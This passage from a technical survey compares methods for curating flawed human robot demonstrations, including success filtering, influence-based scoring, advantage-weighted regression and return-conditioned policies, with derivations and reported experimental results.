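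Filtering also changes how often each starting situation appears in the training data. By the same Bayes formula that applies to actions, each situation's share is multiplied by its success rate divided by the average success rate. If half of the attempts start from an easy position with 90% success and half from a hard one with 30%, the hard position makes up only a quarter of the successes, so the policy has the fewest examples of the position where it needs them most. Taking equal numbers of successful recordings from each starting position prevents this, but only if the hard position has enough successes.

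The third loss is examples of recovery. When an operator drops the key, picks it up and hangs it, the trajectory contains both a mistake and its repair. A success filter keeps this trajectory, but a strict cut on completion time removes it. A robot trained only on flawless recordings will still sometimes drop the key, and it will have no example of how to recover.

### Scoring demonstrations by what the robot does with them

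When every demonstration succeeds, a success filter has nothing to remove. Two methods from 2025 use the outcomes of the robot's own attempts instead. The first is Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*. It works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from all the demonstrations and save copies of it at several points during training.
2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed. Ten attempts per copy can be enough.
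3. Train small networks to predict, from the robot's position at a single moment, whether the attempt will succeed. Each network learns from one copy's attempts, and the one that best predicts the final copy's results wins.
4. Apply that network to every moment of each demonstration and average its predictions.
5. Delete the demonstrations whose average falls below the average for the robot's attempts, then train again.

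On simulated and real robot arms, the resulting policies succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all the demonstrations. These tests used a deliberate mix of reliable and unreliable strategies, which tend to move the arm through different positions. A network that receives only positions would have more trouble distinguishing two demonstrations that follow the same path but differ in, say, when the gripper opens.

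Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tried to trace the robot's successes and failures back to particular demonstrations. They used influence functions, a technique that estimates how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training it again. For a demonstration $\xi$, the score is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ \frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) \right]$$

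Here $\tau$ is one of the robot's attempts, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term $I$ estimates how much the log-probability of the robot's action $a'$ in situation $s'$ would rise if the demonstrator's action $a$ in situation $s$ were given more weight in training. A demonstration scores high if training on it made the robot's actions in successful attempts more likely, and low if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. The engineer deletes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again.

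Agia and colleagues estimated the scores from 100 attempts in simulation and 25 on a real arm. Three tasks on the real arm tested different problems:

- In a rope-tying task, a quarter of the 160 demonstrations came from each of four quality levels, and the worse ones included retries. Curating the data raised the success rate by 38% on average.
- In a second task, the robot had to get a bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator lifted it into position first. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, while policies trained on curated data succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.
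- In a third task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, and the color of the background happened to go with one of two pulling motions. Curation raised success from 44% to 84%.

Demo-SCORE could not run on the bin task at all, since it needs some successes to learn from. In the book task, it appeared to blame the failures on a second book lying on top of the target, when the cause was the background color. (The team had to write its own version of Demo-SCORE.)

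The simulated tests used demonstrations from the six operators that Mandlekar and colleagues recorded, with each operator's skill as a quality label. The effect of filtering depended heavily on the task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but for fitting a square nut, deleting almost any demonstration, even a poor one, made the policy worse. On a two-armed transport task, a variant of CUPID that also penalizes inconsistent demonstrations produced a policy that used less than a third of the data and beat a standard policy trained on all 300 demonstrations. A rival method chose demonstrations labeled as higher quality, but its policies did no better than CUPID's and often did worse.

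CUPID and Demo-SCORE find demonstrations that hurt the trained robot's performance, and these don't always contain mistakes. For example, the operators who slid the bin did nothing wrong, since sliding it worked for them. Both methods also require someone to run a policy trained on flawed data, which can damage a real robot or its surroundings. With CUPID, the engineer still has to decide how many demonstrations to delete.

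### Rankings without outcomes

Newer methods try to avoid using the robot's attempts. Quality over Quantity (QoQ), which Lee and colleagues used to compare recordings with ten known good ones, also uses influence functions. It counts only the best match for each recorded action, because an example of reaching doesn't help judge the quality of a grasp. On the log with staged failures, 99.4% of the steps it selected came from successes, compared with 67.8% for the best competing method. When a real arm had to grasp a banana, the resulting policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method's policy.

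QoQ does not need an outcome label for each recording, but the tests used outcomes in other ways. Someone had to know that the ten reference demonstrations were good. In these two tests, the team also kept as many recordings as there were successes in the log, a number an engineer with an unlabeled log would not know. When a log lacks good references, the robot's own attempts can replace them. Lee and colleagues tried this in a cabinet-opening task, using a version of QoQ that is close to CUPID. They scored each recording by its similarity to five successful attempts minus its similarity to 15 failed ones, and got a better policy than from the full log.

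Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, use no outcomes, policy or good examples. They use a Fourier transform to break the gripper's path into slow and fast oscillations, then add up the power at all frequencies. They expect shaky, hesitant recordings to contain more fast oscillations and so have more power. After they deleted the worst-ranked half of the six operators' demonstrations of the can task, the average skill label of the rest was 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.32 with CUPID, 1.99 with a random choice and 2.67 with a perfect ranking. They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave, and found that filtering the 92 demonstrations this way gave a more successful policy.

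There is a problem with the explanation, though. If $x_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ of $T$, and $X_d(\Omega)$ is the Fourier transform of its coordinate $d$ at frequency $\Omega$, then Parseval's theorem states that

$$\sum_{\Omega} \sum_{d} |X_d(\Omega)|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t \rVert^2$$

The left side is the score, up to a constant. The right side does not depend on the order of the positions, so a smooth path and a jerky one through the same points get the same score. The score rises when the recording is longer or the positions are farther from the origin of the coordinate system. Unless the software leaves out the low frequencies, which is not part of the definition, the method seems to mostly measure duration. That would explain why it ranks these operators well, since the beginners took about twice as long as the experts. Sorting by completion time might then work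 as well.

In the CUPID experiments, the demonstration sets with the best skill labels did not produce the best policies, so even a selection that matched those labels perfectly would not guarantee the best policy.

### Scoring parts of a recording

These methods all reduce a recording to one number, although a mistake may last only a second or two. Bedi tested whether it helps to divide the task into phases (approach, descend, lift, carry), score each phase with the metric that works best there, and average the ranks. In the defective recordings, the gripper opened too early during the lift. Scoring by phase did worse on all three simulated tasks, with success rates of 86.0%, 78.0% and 22.7%, compared with 91.3%, 83.3% and 48.0% when the same metric was used in every phase.

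Bedi's explanation is that averaging dilutes the evidence. If only the lift contains the defect, the ranks from the other three phases are noise, and the one informative rank gets a quarter of the weight. This argument is convincing for any mistake confined to one phase, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Of the 80 demonstrations in each set, 64 had the defect, and every strategy kept 60, so even a perfect ranking would have kept 44 defective demonstrations. Results for the same strategy also ranged from 0% to 100% between training runs on one task. Bedi also claims that the best metric for a phase never carries over to another task, but in the paper's own results, each of the four phases has the same best metric in two of the three tasks.

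Lee and colleagues tried selecting single actions by their QoQ score instead of whole recordings. The selected actions were mostly similar moments of grasping, with few examples of reaching for the object, and the policy trained on them did worse than one trained on whole recordings. They still list as a limitation that their method cannot use the good parts of a flawed recording.

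## Weighting or dropping single actions by estimated advantage

An advantage estimate compares an action only with other actions in the same situation, so it should avoid the bias toward grasping that Lee and colleagues encountered. An ordinary reach and an ordinary grasp both have an advantage of about zero. Training can then use the good parts of a recording that also contains a mistake.

### Where the exponential weights come from

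Peng and colleagues derived the weights in advantage-weighted regression (AWR) from a compromise. The new policy should prefer actions with a high advantage, but it should also stay close to the behavior policy, since the log holds no evidence about actions that nobody took. In a single situation $s$, this means maximizing

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \; - \; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

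The first sum is the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree and grows as they drift apart. The temperature $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. (Peng and colleagues put a limit on the divergence, and $\beta$ enters as the Lagrange multiplier for that limit.)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a \mid s)$ is zero. With a second multiplier $\alpha$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, that gives

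$$A(s,a) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} + 1 \right) + \alpha = 0$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \, \mu(a \mid s) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} \right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody has a formula for $\mu$, but the log is a sample from it, so a network can approximate $\pi^*$ by cloning the log with weights:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)} \exp\!\left( \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} \right) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

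Advantages in a situation average to zero, so $Z(s)$ is at least 1, and it is larger when the actions differ more in quality. The last step leaves out $Z(s)$, which gives such situations more influence on training. In the key log at a temperature of 0.1, $Z$ is about 3 in front of the hook, so that moment counts about three times as much as one at which every action is equally good. This is probably desirable, but random errors in the advantage estimates inflate the weights in the same way.

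### The algorithm

On a fixed log, AWR has five steps.

1. Compute the return-to-go $R_t$ for every step of every recording.
2. Train a value network $V(s)$ to predict the return-to-go from the situation alone, by minimizing the squared error.
3. Subtract the prediction from the return: $A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$.
4. Give each action the weight $\min(\exp(A_t/\beta),\, w_{\max})$.
5. Clone the log with these weights.

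Peng and colleagues designed the method for a program that keeps making new attempts, and they repeated the procedure after each batch. They also ran it on fixed logs of a million steps each, recorded from software agents controlling simulated robots, and the resulting policies did about as well as the agents or better. Subtracting $V$ turned out to be important, because without it every action in an easy situation gets a large weight, whether it was good or bad.

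The temperature is in the same units as the return, so a value that suits a success flag would be far too small for a score that counts seconds. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, avoids this problem by rescaling the advantages and then using a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature moves all the weights toward 1, which turns the method into ordinary cloning, while lowering it lets a few actions with high estimates dominate the training.

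The cap $w_{\max}$ limits this dominance and prevents very large weights from destabilizing training. OGPO uses a cap of 20. With a temperature of 0.1, this cap would give the same weight to all actions with an advantage above 0.30.

### The key log at a temperature of 0.1

Suppose the value model has learned the true average advantages in the invented key log, $+0.16$ for aligning first and $-0.24$ for pushing straight in. The weights are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$ and $e^{-2.4} = 0.09$, and the frequency of the mistake becomes

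$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.09}{0.6 \times 4.95 + 0.4 \times 0.09} = 0.012$$

The mistake falls from 40% to about 1%, and the policy succeeds 89.5% of the time.

But step 3 of the algorithm does not use average advantages. It compares each attempt's own return with the value. A success then has an estimated advantage of $1 - 0.74 = +0.26$ and a weight of 13.5, while a failure has $-0.74$ and a weight of 0.0006. The 20 lucky pushes get exactly the same weight as the 54 successful alignments. The failures practically vanish, and the mistake stays at $20/74$, or 27%, the same as after filtering by success. No temperature can do better:

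| Temperature | Mistake rate with learned average advantages | Mistake rate with each attempt's own outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (plain cloning) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.02% | 27% |

In the column for learned averages, the method averages an action's returns before taking the exponential. In the column for single outcomes, it takes the exponential of each return first, and cloning then averages the results. Because the exponential grows steeply, one lucky attempt can outweigh several poor ones. If an action's returns follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, using single outcomes has the same effect as adding a bonus of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to the action's average return. This bonus favors unpredictable actions and grows as the temperature $\beta$ falls.

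*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this leads to the wrong choice. One action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always gives 0.9, and the first makes up two thirds of the log. When AWR weights actions by single outcomes, it chooses the first more often than the second at every temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, it would choose the first 73% of the time, more than its share of the log. With learned averages, it would do so less than 4% of the time.

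In the key log, the improvement over filtering comes entirely from averaging over attempts. A network averages over them if it learns to predict the return from the situation and the action together, and if it has been trained on enough similar pairs that it can't memorize each result. The low temperature also makes the weights sensitive to estimation error. An error of one standard error in the estimated gap between aligning and pushing changes their relative weights by a factor of 2.4 with 100 attempts and about 16 with ten.

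### Other estimates, and cutting instead of weighting

The main variants differ in how they estimate the advantage and in whether they weight or drop actions. MARWIL (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning) and the basic form of AWR use the attempt's own return to estimate the advantage. Peng and colleagues usually replaced part of that return with the value network's predictions for later steps, which made the estimates less noisy and the results somewhat better.

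Wang, Novikov and colleagues proposed critic-regularized regression (CRR), which trains a second kind of network, $Q(s,a)$, to predict the return after a given action. The network learns from single transitions, and its target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward $r_t$ plus the discounted prediction for the next situation. The advantage is $Q(s,a)$ minus the average of $Q$ over a few actions drawn from the policy being trained. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) appeared at about the same time and is equivalent to the weighted form of CRR.

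Implicit Q-learning (IQL) changes the value that an action has to beat. As Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, it trains $V$ with the lopsided loss

$$\left| \tau - \mathbb{1}[\,Q(s,a) < V(s)\,] \right| \, \big( Q(s,a) - V(s) \big)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the logged actions. With $\tau$ close to 1, underestimates are penalized much more, so $V$ moves toward the value of the best action in the log. This would not affect the single decision in the key log, because it shifts both advantages by the same amount, but in a longer task it changes the value of earlier actions. If an operator grips the key well and then half the time pushes straight in, an ordinary value estimate gives the good grip a lower value because of those later pushes, while IQL values the grip roughly by what the best logged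 follow-up would achieve.

| Method | Advantage estimate | What it does with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MARWIL, basic AWR | The attempt's own return minus $V(s)$ | Weights |
| CRR | $Q(s,a)$ minus the average, or the maximum, of $Q$ over the policy's actions | Weights, or drops actions at or below zero |
| AWAC | $Q(s,a)$ minus the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions | Weights |
| IQL, usual form | $Q(s,a)$ minus a $V(s)$ close to the best logged action | Weights |

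In the key log, a cut at zero on the average advantages would remove every push and keep every alignment. A cut on single outcomes would be a success filter. Cutting uses only the sign of the estimate, so when several ways of approaching a hook are about equally good, small errors in $Q$ determine which of them stay in the log. Weighting gives them nearly equal weights instead.

Neither dropping nor weighting actions works best on every task. In the CRR experiments, dropping scored higher than weighting on six of nine simulated control tasks, including five of the six easier ones. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run, weighting scored 586, dropping 412 and plain cloning 382. A stricter version of dropping, which kept only actions estimated to be better than the best of the policy's samples, scored 226.

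Weighting and dropping both depend on the value model. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) warns that a biased value model undermines the method, and that cuts tend to reject too many actions early in training. A gentler cut based on a statistical test made the rejection rate change more smoothly but did not improve the final policy. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), CRR's performance falls by 20.8% without double Q-learning, which uses two value networks to counter overestimated values, and by 16.5% without layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale.

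### Is the value model the bottleneck?

Most researchers had blamed poor value models when offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning. Park and colleagues tested this by varying how much data the value model got and how much the policy got, in 15,488 training runs on eight kinds of task. They compared AWR with a method called DDPG+BC, which maximizes

$$Q(s, \bar{a}) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

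Here $\bar{a}$ is the policy's average action and $a$ is the logged one. The first term pushes the policy toward the action with the highest estimated value, even if nobody tried it, and the second is ordinary cloning. With the same value models, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking robot with very varied data, it scored 191 to AWR's 99. The scores were closer, 86 to 80, on the kitchen task, where the original recordings come from people but the team had added further data.

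Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, AWR can only blend logged actions, so it can't go beyond them. Second, at a low temperature it learns from few examples, since an action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$. Third, its weights are never negative, so if a situation occurs only once in the log, a flexible network can make the logged action likely there however small its weight is, and AWR becomes plain cloning.

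The last explanation matters most for human mistakes, because long recordings rarely repeat a situation exactly. It supports dropping a bad action altogether, so that the network infers what to do from similar moments. It gives weaker support to DDPG+BC, which relies on the value model's estimates for untried actions, because a log of competent people contains few bad actions from which to learn those estimates.

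The study also found that policies often failed because they reached situations unlike those in the log. When agents kept learning from new attempts, their actions improved in the situations they reached, but their accuracy on logged situations often did not change. Park and colleagues therefore recommend broad data over flawless data, which is another reason not to discard whole recordings for one mistake.

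Two robot projects from 2026 attribute part of the problem to the value model. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps AWR's weighting but replaces its value estimate. Its model rates a specific sequence of 50 actions, assuming that the robot follows the current policy afterwards. The estimate is conservative because it uses the lowest rating from several networks. The table gives success rates in percent from 60 trials per task.

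| Training method | Packing a phone | Folding laundry | Sorting products | Assembling a phone kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 43.3 | 43.0 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| AWR with the attempt's own return | 65.0 | 52.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ALOE | 80.0 | 58.7 | 87.0 | 95.0 |

RECAP, a method that gives the policy a good-or-bad label as an input, reached 70.0% on the phone kit. These robots practiced over several rounds while people stepped in to correct them, rather than learning from a fixed log. The corrections create a problem for AWR because when a person rescues the robot after a bad grasp, the return is high and the grasp looks harmless. The same thing can happen in a log of pure demonstrations. If the operator always recovers from a drop, the drop adds only a few seconds to the log, but a robot that is worse at recovering may never finish.

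ALOE's policy-side ablation tested only whether to clip the exponent, which made a difference of 2 to 5 percentage points, so it does not contradict the comparison with DDPG+BC.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OVOGO*, used a fixed dataset of 100 attempts by a robot policy and 50 demonstrations for each simulated task. They trained several value models, then used each one to improve the policy by letting it generate new actions and reinforcing those the model rated higher. On a set of two-armed tasks, a model trained only on logged returns raised success from 60.70% to only 60.97%. That model gave nearly the same rating to every action the policy might take in a given situation. When the team also trained the model to rank actions, success rose to 68.17%. Training it to rank actions without using returns lowered success to 55.90%.

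How the policy uses the ratings also matters. Picking the best of eight candidate actions with the full value model gave 64.23%. These results suggest that a model can predict the returns from different situations well and still be useless for choosing between actions.

### Removing setbacks from human demonstrations

If the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of the next $k$ actions is roughly the change in value over those steps:

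$$A_t \approx V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

In other words, an engineer can run a value or progress model along a recording and look for drops. Luck within those $k$ steps still affects the estimate, but luck later in the attempt does not. *GR-RL*, the shoe-lacing project, applies this to human demonstrations as follows:

1. Annotators mark the moments at which the operator had to try again.
2. For each mark, the team copies the recording up to that point and labels the copy a failure. A successful recording with three retries yields three failures as well as the original success.
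3. A value network learns from all of them, with a reward only for success. Its output stays between 0 and 1 and works as a measure of progress.
4. The team drops a sample if the predicted progress falls by more than a threshold during the actions that the policy would learn from it.
5. The policy clones the rest.

Because progress rises again while the operator repairs the error, the repair can stay in the training data when the mistake goes.

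Dropping these samples raised the success rate from 45.7% to 61.6%, and much of the gain came from threading the lace through the eyelet. The project's final figure of 83.3% also reflects mirrored copies of the data and practice on the robot. A simpler progress model, trained to predict the share of time elapsed, missed failures of a few millimeters. Its output also stayed almost flat when the robot deliberately put the lace down for a better grip, while the value network's output jumped. The project compared dropping with plain cloning but not with weighting, so its results don't show whether dropping or weighting is better for human data.

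In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a different progress model for folding T-shirts. Elapsed time is a poor label for progress in this task because a crumpled shirt may need many more movements than a neat one, so a flattened shirt could appear 20% of the way through one recording and 80% of the way through another. Instead, annotators divided some of the recordings into stages, and the team gave each stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to its average share of the time. One network learned to recognize the stage and another to estimate the progress within it.

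The team then weighted each short sequence of actions by its change in predicted progress, $\hat{r}$. Sequences with negative progress get a weight of 0, and those above a threshold get 1. In between, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\hat{r} - (m - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of $\hat{r}$. If the average sequence gained 2 points of progress with a standard deviation of 2, for example, a sequence with average progress would have a weight of 0.5 and a complete pause would have 0.25. The rule removes setbacks but only plays down hesitation.

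On real robots, the weighted policy folded 83% of shirts that started flat and 67% of those that started crumpled, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning. This gain is far larger than GR-RL's, probably in part because the policy's training data contained many poor recordings.

OGPO shows how hard it can be to tell what causes such gains. Gao and colleagues split recordings wherever the gripper opened or closed, gave each piece a goal, and rewarded progress toward it. They used a vision-language model to judge which pieces of failed recordings had reached their goals. With AWAC-style weights, success on a popular set of simulated tasks rose from 77.1% to 97.1%, but the starting policy had learned from only a few demonstrations, and plain cloning of the full set reached 96.85%. The benefit was clearer when the team reversed the gripper command for 20 steps during an attempt, with OGPO succeeding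 in 87.7% of trials and cloning in 76.8%.

### Rare mistakes

The main weakness of all these methods is that a value model can't accurately estimate the value of errors that are rare in its training data. Suppose the operator had pushed straight in on only 2 of 100 attempts. There is a one-in-four chance that both succeeded. If they did, the value model would rate pushing above aligning, and AWR at a temperature of 0.1 would raise the share of pushes from 2% to about 5%. A network can do better if the log contains similar errors elsewhere, but careful operators make few of them.

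The projects that worked well on human data created their own examples of the failures it lacked. GR-RL cut successful recordings short at the retries. SARM excluded recordings with serious mistakes from its progress model's training data and added videos that partly ran backwards. The reversed footage made no difference to the model's accuracy on new demonstrations, but it raised the number of robot attempts whose outcomes the model classified correctly from 30 to 35 out of 36. Reversed footage is still a limited substitute for real mistakes, because it looks more like a shirt coming unfolded than a sleeve folded the wrong way.

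A robot's failed attempts are another source of training data for the value model, and both ALOE and OVOGO use them. However, the robot's errors may differ from people's errors.

Some labels count mistakes as good actions. OGPO marks every piece of a successful recording as completed, with progress rising evenly, so a fumble in the middle gets the same progress reward as the steps around it. OVOGO ranks the logged action in a successful attempt above slightly altered copies of it. This ranking is right on average. Adding small random changes to the policy's actions lowered its success rate from 60.7% to 56.1%, and doubling the size of the changes lowered it to 49.4%. But the ranking is often wrong during a fumble, and the value model then learns to score the fumble above a nearby action that might have avoided it.

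## Conditioning a policy on the return

A return-conditioned policy is trained by ordinary behavior cloning, except that it takes the return as an extra input. The return comes straight from the log, so the policy needs no value model.

### Training and use

1. For every step of every recording, compute the return-to-go $R_t$.
2. Train a network to predict the logged action $a_t$ from the situation $s_t$ and the return-to-go $R_t$.
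3. To run the policy, choose a target return for the whole attempt and feed it to the network with the first situation.
4. After each action, subtract the reward that has just arrived from the target, and feed in the new target with the next situation.

With a success flag, the reward is zero until the end, so the target stays at 1. If the score counts time, each step has a reward of −1. A target of −150 then means finishing in 150 steps, and it becomes −149 after the first step. If the robot hasn't finished after 150 steps, the target reaches 0. No step in the log has that label, so the network has to extrapolate.

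Labeling each step separately can preserve good steps that filtering whole recordings would discard. When the operator drops the key and recovers quickly, a strict cut on completion time removes the whole recording. With separate labels, the return-to-go once the key is on the table may be as good as any in the log, so the network learns the recovery as a good example. However, the steps before the drop all get a low return, even if the operator did them well.

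Decision Transformer predicts each action from the entries before it in the sequence $R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$ The model receives only the most recent steps, 20 for simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. Chen and colleagues introduce the idea with the toy problem of finding the shortest path through a network of points. They trained their model only on random walks, with a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal. When they had it favor high returns at each point, it produced the shortest paths, although nobody had deliberately demonstrated them.

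RvS, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, is much simpler. Emmons and colleagues used an ordinary network with two hidden layers, which receives the current situation and the average reward still to come:

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H-t+1} \sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'}$$

Here $H$ is the maximum length of an attempt. On twelve logs of simulated walking robots, this network scored 54.7 on average and Decision Transformer 57.0, so the transformer adds little there. Size and regularization mattered more. The network needs enough capacity to represent both good and bad behavior at once. On a small set of human kitchen demonstrations, it also needed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. Two settings that predicted held-out actions almost equally well gave returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4, so prediction error isn't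 a reliable way to choose between them.

### The same policy as filtering

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training recovers the true frequency of each action among recordings with a given return. Bayes' rule turns that into

$$\pi(a \mid s, R^*) = \mu(a \mid s) \, \frac{P_\mu(R^* \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(R^* \mid s)}$$

where $R^*$ is the target. The policy takes the behavior policy's habits and multiplies each action's frequency by how much more often than average it led to exactly this return.

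For a success flag with a target of 1, the fraction is the action's success rate divided by the average success rate, so the formula is the same as the one for filtering by success. In the invented key log, the policy therefore still pushes the key straight in 27% of the time, as it would if the engineer had deleted the failures. With a target of 0, the same network would push the key straight in 77% of the time, since 20 of the 26 failures began that way.

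The two methods can still differ on a real log because it is finite. Conditioning keeps the useful parts of failed recordings, but the network has to learn how to fail as well as how to succeed. Omori and colleagues compared the two methods by training Decision Transformer on full logs and on filtered ones. The full logs gave a slightly better score on nine logs of simulated walking robots (75.4 against 72.9), while the filtered logs gave a slightly better success rate on two robot-arm tasks (91% against 86%). Neither gap is large compared with the variation between training runs.

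### Three conditions for reaching the target

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved how far the policy can fall short of its target, even with unlimited data. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting situation, the logged behavior reaches the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
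2. **Near-determinism.** An action in a given situation has one usual result, and something else happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. **A consistent target.** The target after a step equals the target before it minus the reward received, as in step 4 of the procedure.

If $f(s_1)$ is the target at the start, $J(\pi)$ the policy's average return, and each of the $H$ steps earns between 0 and 1, then

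$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

When the environment is deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the policy gets exactly its target return. If that target is also the highest possible return, the policy is optimal.

The term $1/\alpha$ appears because flukes can make up a large part of a small group. If 1% of recordings reach the target and flukes happen 0.5% of the time, half of the recordings the policy imitates could be flukes. The $H^2$ appears because something can go wrong at each of $H$ steps, and the policy can lose up to $H$ points each time.

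The guarantee weakens quickly for long tasks. Take an attempt of 143 steps, the average for the experts who put a can in a bin, and suppose it can earn a point at every step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 245 points, more than the 143 anyone could earn. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 10%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00006. This is a worst case, and most tasks are probably kinder. (The paper also has small examples with random rewards that come close to it, which belong with the problem of lucky outcomes.)

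The key log does not meet the second condition, because pushing the key straight in works only half the time. The policy is conditioned on a return of 1 but gets 0.79.

Finite data adds another error. If $L$ is the average error of the trained network, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the ideal policy visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the log does, the additional loss is at most

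$$\frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

Here the coverage $\alpha$ has to hold in every situation, not only at the start. According to the analysis, the statistical part of this loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it could take 16 times as much data.

### When good returns are too rare

Return coverage can be tiny even in a task without chance events. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built an example that amounts to a choice between two workstations. Each correct action earns 1 point at the first station and half a point at the second. After one wrong action, no later action earns points. The demonstrators act correctly only 10% of the time at the first station and 50% of the time at the second. The best plan is to choose the first station and act correctly every time.

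A moderate target return leads the policy to the wrong station. Earning 3 points at the first station takes three correct actions, which has a probability of about $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Earning them at the second station takes six, which has a probability of about $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. Recordings with a return of 3 therefore come mostly from the second station, and a policy with a target of 3 usually goes there too.

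Only a target above $H/2$ is out of reach for the second station. In a 20-step task, reaching such a target takes more than ten correct actions in a row at the first station, which happens less than once in $10^{10}$ recordings. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. A dynamic programming method avoids this because it learns from single steps. The log contains many correct actions at the first station, and the method can calculate the return from a chain of them.

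Human operators are much better than these demonstrators, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Someone who gets 10% of decisions wrong completes fifty decisions without an error about once in 200 attempts. If the return counted every error, an engineer who conditioned on a perfect return would have only one or two matching recordings in a typical log.

### Choosing the target

Choosing a target return is easy when the return is a success flag but not when it is a score, because a low target conditions the policy on mediocre behavior and a high one may never have occurred in the logs.

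Emmons and colleagues tried a range of target returns on a log that mixed recordings of a half-trained walking robot and an expert one. A target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. The policy could imitate either robot but could not perform at a level between them. They ended up tuning the target for every task, which requires running the policy.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, ran RvS with three fixed targets, which they set as fractions of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. The best target depends on the log:

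| Log | Target 0.7 | Target 0.9 | Target 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, half-trained | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Running robot, from the start of training | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopping robot, half-trained and expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walking robot, half-trained and expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

When the log contains expert recordings, a high target works well. When it does not, asking for more gives less.

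Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) studied this collapse in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. On a log from a walking robot's early training, the return RvS achieved rose with the target until the target reached roughly the best return in the log, then dropped sharply. Decision Transformer's return stayed level. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer could be unaffected by a strange target because the return is a separate entry in its input sequence. When they merged the return and the situation into one entry, its performance collapsed too. Its stability may come partly from the target having little influence on its actions.

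The target return, like the cutoff in filtered BC, has to suit the starting position. The log may contain a 60-step finish for a key that starts next to the hook, but none that fast for a key that starts at the far end of the table. A sensible target is based on the returns of the best recordings with a similar start.

### Reweighting and a conservative penalty

Nguyen and colleagues propose two changes to training, which they call ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC). The first shows the network good recordings more often. It sorts the recordings into 20 bins by return and draws from bin $b$ with a probability proportional to

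$$\frac{n_b}{n_b + \lambda} \, \exp\!\left( - \frac{R_{\max} - \bar{R}_b}{\kappa} \right)$$

where $n_b$ is the bin's share of the log, $\bar{R}_b$ its average return and $R_{\max}$ the best return in the log. A small $\kappa$ favors high returns more strongly. The first factor keeps a bin with only a handful of recordings from dominating.

If the network's input is the return of the whole recording, this reweighting would not change the learned policy with unlimited data. The weight depends only on the return, so the relative frequencies of actions at a given return stay the same. Any benefit comes from using more of the network's limited capacity on the returns that matter.

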